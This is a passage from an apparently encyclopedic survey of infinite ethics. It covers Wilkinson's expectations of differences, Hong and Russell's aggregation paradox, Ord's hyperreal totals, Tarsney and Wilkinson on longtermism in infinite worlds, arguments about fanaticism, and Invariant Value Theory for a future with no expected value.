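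Wilkinson admits that some people will find it worse to choose an option that gives every individual worse prospects. Meacham can also avoid violating Guaranteed Betterness, because he assumes only finitely many possible outcomes. Under that assumption, if Additivity ranks the outcomes, Local Expectations can't violate the principle, since a weighted sum of finitely many losses is always a loss. But the assumption is restrictive, because someone who doesn't know how long a technology will take to work, and can't put an upper limit on the delay, already faces infinitely many possible outcomes.

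### Expectations of differences

In his own method, expectations of differences, Wilkinson adds up the value differences within each outcome before bringing in the probabilities. Choose one of the possible worlds as a baseline, with local values *V*\*(*l*). Each option's score is

Σ over worlds *W* of [probability of *W* × Σ over locations *l* of (*V*_W(*l*) − *V*\*(*l*))].

The option with the higher score is better, and calculating the scores doesn't require a total value for any world. Suppose a lottery gives an even chance of 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1… or 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1…, and the alternative is 1 everywhere for sure. If we take 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1… as the baseline, the lottery's other outcome is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 units better and the sure world is 2 units better. The lottery scores 2.5, the average of 5 and 0, and the sure world scores 2, so the lottery is better. In Egregious Energy, the energy source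 scores −∞ and the alternative scores 0.

Wilkinson derives this rule from Stochastic Dominance and two other axioms. Separability for lotteries requires that adding the same local values to every possible outcome of both options never changes their ranking. Finite Expectations requires us to rank options by ordinary expected value whenever the expected totals are finite.

The rule doesn't work if the scores are infinite on both sides or undefined. Suppose the choice is between 1, 0, 1, 0… for sure and a lottery with an even chance of 3 everywhere or 0 everywhere. Every difference in total is infinite, so Wilkinson compares the steps between the worlds instead. The step up from 0 everywhere to the sure world is 1, 0, 1, 0…, and the step from there to 3 everywhere is 2, 3, 2, 3…. The upper step is more than twice as large as the lower one, because doubling the lower one gives 2, 0, 2, 0….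 If the lower step counts as 1 unit, the lottery offers an even chance of gaining more than 2 units or losing 1 compared with the sure world. Its expected gain is more than 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 unit, so the lottery is better.

In general, we list all the possible worlds from worst to best. For each world *W*ᵢ, let Δ*p*ᵢ be how much more likely the first option is than the second to produce *W*ᵢ or better. Then choose one step as the unit and give the step up to *W*ᵢ a size *k*ᵢ. The first option is at least as good if

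Σ Δ*p*ᵢ × *k*ᵢ ≥ 0.

The step sizes don't have to be exact. We may understate a step where Δ*p*ᵢ is positive and overstate one where Δ*p*ᵢ is negative, because both errors count against the first option.

Wilkinson derives this stronger rule by keeping Stochastic Dominance and Separability and adding two axioms. Independence requires that the ranking of two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. Extrapolated Expectations concerns a lottery that gives a world *W*, whose values are all above 0, with probability *p*, and otherwise gives a world with value 0 everywhere. Under this axiom, the lottery is exactly as good as a world with *p* times each of *W*'s values. His proof uses a lemma that covers only lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes.

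The method gives no verdict if the possible worlds have different locations, or if we can't compare the sizes of the steps. To illustrate the second case, suppose we compare a guaranteed 1, 0, 1, 0… with a lottery that has a 49 per cent chance of 2 everywhere and otherwise gives 0 everywhere. The lower step is now 1, 0, 1, 0… and the upper step is 1, 2, 1, 2…. Additivity shows that the upper step is larger, which would make the lottery better if the chance were 50 per cent. But it doesn't show that the upper step is even 1.1 times as large, because 1.1, 0, 1.1, 0… has more value at every second location, so we can't show that the lottery is better at 49 per cent. We can't show that it is worse either, because no multiple of the lower step is as large as the upper one.

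Wilkinson replies that Local Expectations doesn't rank this pair either, and that a stronger ranking of worlds would help. If the locations are evenly spaced along a line, SE1 ranks the upper step as more than twice the size of the lower. The lottery is then better, because 0.49 × 2 − 0.51 = 0.47, which is positive. He adds in a note that his own ranking of worlds would let the method compare the options in almost every realistic decision.

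Chaotic effects undermine that claim. To apply Wilkinson's method to Rita's choice, we would have to rank her possible outcomes or add up the differences between them, and we can do neither. Local Expectations gives her the obvious answer. It also agrees with every verdict his method gives when there are finitely many possible outcomes and Additivity ranks them. His method does better in cases like Egregious Energy, but if he is right about chaos, most of our choices are more like Rita's.

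### Hong and Russell's paradox

Local Expectations judges an option location by location, and Wilkinson judges it outcome by outcome. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, show that these two ways of judging conflict even for people who don't think that goodness is a sum. They start from two principles:

- **Ex Ante Pareto.** If one option is at least as good as another for each person, taking the risks into account, it is at least as good overall.
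- **Statewise Dominance.** If one option is sure to turn out better than another, however chance events go, it is the better option.

In their main example, infinitely many people form two teams. Each team has groups of 2, 16, 512 and so on, with 2^(*n*²) people in the *n*th group. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads.

In One Team Wins, a separate flip picks a team. If heads first comes up on flip *n*, everyone in that team's *n*th group gets a cake. In Both Teams Can Win, nobody gets a cake if the first flip is heads. If heads first comes up on flip *n* + 1, everyone in the *n*th group of both teams gets a cake.

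| First heads on flip | Cakes in One Team Wins | Cakes in Both Teams Can Win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 512 | 32 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

Everyone in an *n*th group has a 1 in 2^(*n*+1) chance of a cake in either game. The games are therefore equally good for each person, and by Ex Ante Pareto they are equally good overall. But whatever happens, more people get cake in One Team Wins, so by Statewise Dominance it is better.

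Hong and Russell generalize the paradox using only two weak assumptions. The first is that gains to other people can outweigh any loss to finitely many people. The second is that a good enough prize can make up for losing a chance of some benefit, as long as the chance of the prize is at least as high. Many theories that are averse to risk or give priority to the worst off accept both. Denying the first leads either to counting some people for less or to something close to the view that an option is better only if it is worse for nobody. On that view, saving a drowning child doesn't make the world better if doing so muddies your shoes. Denying the second means that a larger chance of a benefit may be worse for you than a smaller chance of the same benefit.

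Defenders of Local Expectations will sometimes have to choose an option that is certain to turn out worse, and Hong and Russell agree with Wilkinson that this is "a pretty devastating problem". Wilkinson has to give up Ex Ante Pareto, which is also a serious drawback. An option that gives everyone a smaller risk of some harm can then be worse than one that gives everyone a larger risk of the same harm.

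This drawback adds to the one Wilkinson accepted when he rejected Pareto over persons. Nobody changes places in Egregious Energy, so he overrides the prospects of every position as well as every person. Hong and Russell also note that he hasn't proved his principles are consistent with one another.

### Giving infinite worlds a number

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tries to restore totals, so that we can take expectations in the usual way. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, he uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite ones that obey the same basic arithmetic. He adds up a world's values in a fixed order and treats the sequence of running totals as a single number. A world with 1 everywhere has running totals 1, 2, 3…, which Ord calls ω. A world with 2 everywhere is worth 2ω, and a world with values 0, 1, 1, 1… is worth ω − 1. Bostrom's paper includes a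 similar proposal that Ord suggested to him in 2004, and Marcus Pivato developed the idea independently in 2008.

We can use these numbers to compare the lottery and the sure world that Additivity left unranked. The lottery's 49 per cent chance of 2ω is worth 0.98ω, and the sure world 1, 0, 1, 0… is worth about ω/2, so the lottery is better.

These numbers are less useful when running totals keep changing sign. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … has running totals 1, −1, 2, −2, and so on. Its value is about ω/2 if the odd-numbered totals determine it and about −ω/2 if the even-numbered ones do. A mathematical object called an ultrafilter settles every such question, but nobody can fully specify one, and different ultrafilters give different answers. If we accept only the rankings on which all ultrafilters agree, one world is better than another exactly when its running total eventually stays ahead,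 so Rita's final outcomes remain unranked.

Egregious Energy is also a problem, because it has infinitely many possible outcomes, each with infinite negative value, and Ord acknowledges that his method doesn't directly define infinite sums of infinite numbers. We could instead take the expected running total at each stage, but this brings back the verdict of Local Expectations, as Wilkinson points out about Bostrom's version.

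Ord faces a similar conflict in the St Petersburg game, in which you win 2^*n* units if a coin first lands heads on flip *n*. Every possible prize is finite, but Ord's method gives the game an infinite expected value, roughly log₂ ω. A ticket is then just as good as a sure outcome with that infinite value, even though the ticket is certain to yield less. Guaranteed Betterness rules this out. Ord's best guess is that we should give up this kind of principle in infinite cases, while Wilkinson concludes the opposite from Egregious Energy.

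## What infinite value means for the case for longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The usual argument starts from how large that future could be. Human civilization could last for millions or billions of years and spread across much of the reachable universe, so nearly everyone who ever lives may be yet to be born. Suppose that a life counts for the same whenever someone lives it, that an outcome is better the more total value it contains, and that we should rank risky options by expected value. Then even a very small change in humanity's chance of a good long-term future can matter more than an action's effects on people alive today.

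An infinite universe threatens the argument for longtermism, because preventing human extinction can't raise a total, or an expected total, that is already infinite. Some solutions to this problem also weaken longtermism. Steep discounting, for example, gives the far future almost no weight.

Wilkinson worked on these questions at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, as a visitor in late 2019 and early 2020 and as a research fellow from 2021. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (2023), later a chapter in the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*, Tarsney and Wilkinson call the theory behind the usual argument for longtermism "risk-neutral totalism". They claim that we can probably extend it to infinite worlds, and that we may then ignore any part of the universe we can't predictably affect. But they concede that in some improbable physical scenarios we predictably affect infinitely many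 lives, and that these scenarios remain an unsolved problem.

### Ignoring what we can't predictably affect

Tarsney and Wilkinson look for principles that nearly all existing rankings of infinite worlds satisfy, rather than choosing between the rankings. For outcomes, the principle is Additivity, which lets us add up the differences between two worlds location by location. In their example, two infinite worlds differ at only three locations.

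| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Second world | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to 1, so the first world is better. We get the same answer by comparing only the subtotals for the first three locations, which are 2 and 1.

Someone who doesn't know what the outcomes will be needs a similar principle for lotteries. For each location *l* and each amount of value *v*, take the probability that the first option gives the location that value, subtract the probability that the second option does, and multiply by *v*. The first option is better if the sum of all these terms,

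Σ *v* × (P₁(*V*(*l*) = *v*) − P₂(*V*(*l*) = *v*)),

is positive in whatever order we add them. Suppose a vaccine raises one child's chance of a full life, worth 1, from 90 to 95 per cent, while infinitely many people elsewhere have an even chance of a good life either way. The terms for everyone else are zero, so vaccinating is better by 0.05. Vaccinating could even change which of the distant people do well, as long as each person's chances stay the same.

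Almost every proposed ranking of infinite worlds satisfies Additivity. Tarsney and Wilkinson know of only three exceptions, all of which violate Pareto for every kind of location. Additivity works for persons as well as positions, so Askell can accept this argument as readily as Wilkinson can. The argument doesn't depend on expansionism, and the problems with SE1 and SE2 don't affect it.

They also say that every existing method for comparing lotteries implies the second principle, given Additivity. This is true of Local Expectations but doubtful for Wilkinson's own expectations of differences, which yields no ranking when an action has chaotic effects. Wilkinson could still conclude that it is better for Rita to write. If her uncertainty about the chaotic effects is the same whether she writes or watches television, then writing makes every possible future better by *k* lives and leaves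 its probability unchanged. He would only have to let Stochastic Dominance apply when some of the possible outcomes are incomparable.

This helps longtermism only if our predictable effects are finite, and there is some evidence that they are. No effect can travel faster than light, and the universe will eventually become too cold and uniform for life as we know it, so we can influence only finitely many such lives. But random fluctuations might go on producing brains, and occasionally whole civilizations, forever after this "heat death". Tarsney and Wilkinson regard this as the most plausible way for our actions to have infinitely many effects. Slight changes in gravity can alter the fluctuations, so what we do may well determine which brains appear. However, we have no evidence that any option makes a particular brain more likely at a particular place and time, so the probabilities are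 equal and these brains cancel out when we compare options.

*Eternal futures and finite agency*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the idea of an affectable part of the universe. According to the essay, longtermism assumes eternalism, the view that past, present and future are equally real, and it is unclear how anyone could affect a future that already exists. This isn't a strong objection, because a future event can be as real as a present one and still depend on what we do now. The calculation requires only the probabilities of what would happen under each option.

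### Infinite effects that we could predict

Other physical hypotheses are harder to set aside. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or to build computers that complete infinitely many operations in a finite time and so simulate infinitely many minds. If there is any chance of this, whatever makes humanity more likely to survive the century also makes it slightly more likely that infinitely many extra people will exist. The problem therefore arises in the choices that longtermism is about, though a choice like what to eat for breakfast probably has no such predictable effect.

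It would arise more widely if evidential decision theory is correct. On that theory, you should judge an option partly by what choosing it would tell you about the rest of the world. In a spatially infinite universe, your choice is evidence about the choices of infinitely many people just like you.

Some infinite effects are easy to compare. Suppose an action raises the probability of an infinite happy population from 50 to 51 per cent. If each life is worth 1, each possible person adds 0.01 in expected value, so the total gain is infinite and no finite loss can outweigh it. Effects like this would almost certainly lie in the far future, so they strengthen the case for longtermism.

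The difficulty comes when an action is better for infinitely many people and worse for infinitely many others. In one of Tarsney and Wilkinson's examples, our choice affects how equal an infinite future society will be. People have values of 2, 6, 2, 6 and so on in the less equal version, and 3, 4, 3, 4 and so on in the more equal one. Subtracting the second set of values from the first gives −1, 2, −1, 2 and so on, and the sum of these differences depends on the order in which we add them. In another example, our choice affects whether a population will exist with infinitely many good lives, worth 1 each, and infinitely many bad ones, worth −1 each.

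Here it does matter whether we accept expansionism. If people in the first example live one after another at regular intervals, the less equal society's lead is −1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 3 and so on, so that society is better according to SE1. In the second example, if good and bad lives alternate, starting with a good one, the running total alternates between 1 and 0. SE1 doesn't rank this population against an empty future, and SE2 ranks it higher only because the good life came first. A newly created universe may also have no position in our space and time, and then a region expanding from here will never reach it.

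Tarsney and Wilkinson therefore conclude that if the correct extension of risk-neutral totalism can compare most of these options, the case for longtermism survives and probably becomes stronger. If it leaves most of them incomparable, they think we would have good reason to reject risk-neutral totalism. We could then discount the future, favour those close to us, count only people who will exist whatever we do, or ignore very small probabilities. Each of these views makes longtermism harder to defend, and they find each less plausible than totalism. They admit that nobody yet knows what the correct extension is.

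### Tiny chances of enormous value

Letting a slight chance of infinite value outweigh any finite loss is a form of fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than a certain modest good. Longtermists sometimes reason similarly about finite futures. *On two arguments for fanaticism* (Russell 2023) cites an estimate by Bostrom that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one part in 10²⁴ would be better than saving a hundred thousand lives.

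Wilkinson argues in *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) that we should accept fanaticism, the view that for any finite value *v* and any probability *ε* above zero, there is some finite value *V* so large that a chance *ε* of *V* is better than *v* for certain. His arguments assume that we add up value in finite worlds but don't need a ranking of infinite ones.

In Wilkinson's opening example, Dyson's Wager, you can give $2,000 either to a charity that is certain to save someone from malaria or to research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. The research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admits that his intuition favours the malaria charity, but he points out that people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100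 chance of a false match as when it had a 1 in 1 million chance.

He then argues that denying fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. For example, we would have to refuse some attractive trades. A 0.999999 chance of saving ten billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain. It also seems worthwhile to multiply that chance by 0.999999 again if the number of lives rises enough. After about 14 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, and more trades can make it as low as we like. Given transitivity, anyone who accepts every trade is a fanatic. Wilkinson concedes that a critic might reasonably refuse one of the trades.

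His next argument is a dilemma about scale. Suppose that no prize with probability *ε*, however large, is better than a sure gain of *v*. If some such prize is better than a smaller sure gain, then multiplying all the values in that choice by a large enough number changes the ranking, although the choice has the same structure. If no such prize is better than even the smallest sure gain, then there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

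Denying fanaticism also makes our choices depend on remote events that we can't affect. Suppose you think a 1 in 1,000 chance of an enormous prize is no better than a sure gain of 1. You are also unsure how much value ancient Egypt contained, and your uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with much thicker tails. It is centred on 0, with a 50 per cent chance that the value is within 1,000 units of 0. Without either option, the total value has a 50 per cent chance of being at least 0. The sure gain raises this chance by about 0.03 percentage points and the gamble raises it by 0.05. If the prize is large enough, the gamble also gives a better chance of reaching any other total, so by Stochastic Dominance it is better once you account for your uncertainty about Egypt.

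Wilkinson's last argument, which he finds the most compelling, replaces Egypt with the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still have much to learn. Suppose years of research would tell you exactly how much value it contained. Adding a known amount to every outcome shouldn't change how you rank your options, so whatever you learned, you would again judge the gamble no better than the sure gain. But until you do the research, you have to judge the gamble better.

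Russell shows that the premises of this last argument are inconsistent. Wilkinson assumes that if one option wouldn't be better than another no matter what you learned, it isn't better now. But if fanaticism is true, some lotteries, like the St Petersburg game, are better than each of their possible outcomes. If two such games are played independently and the second has slightly higher payouts, the second is better by Stochastic Dominance. But once you learn what the second paid, playing the first is better than that payout, whatever it was. Fanaticism therefore conflicts with the assumption Wilkinson uses to support it.

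Russell also weakens the argument about Egypt. Russell compares a St Petersburg game that pays out in happy people with two other lotteries that have the same odds but one fewer person in every prize. The first lottery is better than either of the others. But Russell uses an extra coin flip to arrange the two worse lotteries so that together they always create exactly as many people as two copies of the better one. If we could always ignore what happens in distant galaxies, two copies of the better lottery would be better than the two worse ones, even though both pairs always create the same number of happy people. So anyone who ranks outcomes by that number and accepts Stochastic Dominance must sometimes let distant events matter, whether or not they are a fanatic.

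These objections don't affect the dilemma about scale, and Russell doesn't claim that fanaticism is false. He even proves that we must be fanatical about either very good or very bad outcomes, given a weaker version of Wilkinson's assumption and several other assumptions. He finds every consistent position strange and doesn't commit to any.

### A future with no expected value

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, assumes that every possible outcome has finite value and argues that the future may still have no expected value. The Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek published in 2004, shows how this can happen. You flip a coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* flips, you win 2^*n*/*n* when *n* is odd and lose that amount when *n* is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

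1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order the terms add up to about 0.69. If we instead add two gains before each loss, the same terms add up to about 1.04, and other orders can give any total. The possible outcomes have no privileged order, so the game has no expected value.

The Cauchy distribution has the same problem. Its simplest form gives a value *v* the probability density 1/(π(1 + *v*²)). The positive values contribute +∞ to the expected value and the negative ones −∞, so the sum is undefined even though the curve is symmetric about 0.

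Wilkinson gives a model on which the value of the future behaves similarly. In it, our descendants settle many galaxies. As space expands, the settlements move so far apart that no disaster can spread between them, so humanity dies out only if a separate disaster strikes each one. Each settlement is at least as likely to found another as to die out, and life in the settlements may be good or bad on average. If founding and dying out are equally likely, the chance of exceeding a given total falls only about tenfold when that total is made a hundred times larger. The good futures then contribute +∞ to the expected value and the bad ones −∞.

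If this model has any probability above zero, however small, the future as a whole has no expected value, and expected value theory can't rank any two options, even two breakfast cereals with exactly the same prospects. The principle that Tarsney and Wilkinson use for lotteries can compare the cereals, because it cancels equal probabilities at each location. But it doesn't determine whether we should reduce the risk of extinction, because a higher chance of survival adds infinite sums of both good and bad.

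Wilkinson's solution, Invariant Value Theory, fixes the order of addition. Line up an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, and let *v*(*P*) be the value at a fraction *P* of the way along by probability, so that *v*(0.5) is the median. Remove a slice of probability *ε* from each end, work out the expected value of what remains, and let *ε* shrink towards zero:

IV = lim_(*ε*→0) ∫ from *ε* to 1 − *ε* of *v*(*P*) d*P*.

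This method gives 0 for a Cauchy distribution centred on 0, because the two sides cancel at every stage. It gives about 0.69 for the Pasadena game. If an option has an ordinary expected value, the method gives that value.

Wilkinson compares two options by applying the method to the difference between their values at each *P*. Saving a life raises the value by the same amount at every point, so saving the life is better by that amount. A political reform that makes future lives more likely to be good also raises the value at every point. Reducing the risk of extinction is better if the model's future is more likely to be good than bad, worse if it is more likely to be bad, and neutral if the chances are equal.

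These verdicts can support longtermism more strongly than the usual argument. If the future is more likely to be good than bad, the slightest increase in humanity's chance of survival is better than saving any finite number of people today. Anyone who finds fanaticism implausible will also find this conclusion hard to believe.

Wilkinson considers the objection that removing equal slices from both ends is arbitrary. He replies that only equal slices give every symmetric lottery the value at its midpoint, which is what a risk-neutral person should want. More seriously, the theory violates Independence, the axiom that mixing two options with a third in the same proportion doesn't change how they rank. Wilkinson answers that any theory that satisfies Independence in these cases must violate some other very plausible condition. But the stronger form of expectations of differences relies on Independence,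 so he can't combine the two theories as they stand.

Russell makes a more general criticism that also applies here. He argues that with infinitely many possible outcomes and no limit on population, ranking options by expected total value leaves many of them unranked, and that no extension of this theory can be as elegant as the original is in finite cases. One alternative is to give extremely good and bad outcomes less weight than their full value, which can restore a definite ranking but gives up neutrality about risk. Wilkinson thinks Invariant Value Theory makes this unnecessary for the model he describes, but he accepts that it might also fail for more complicated models of the future.
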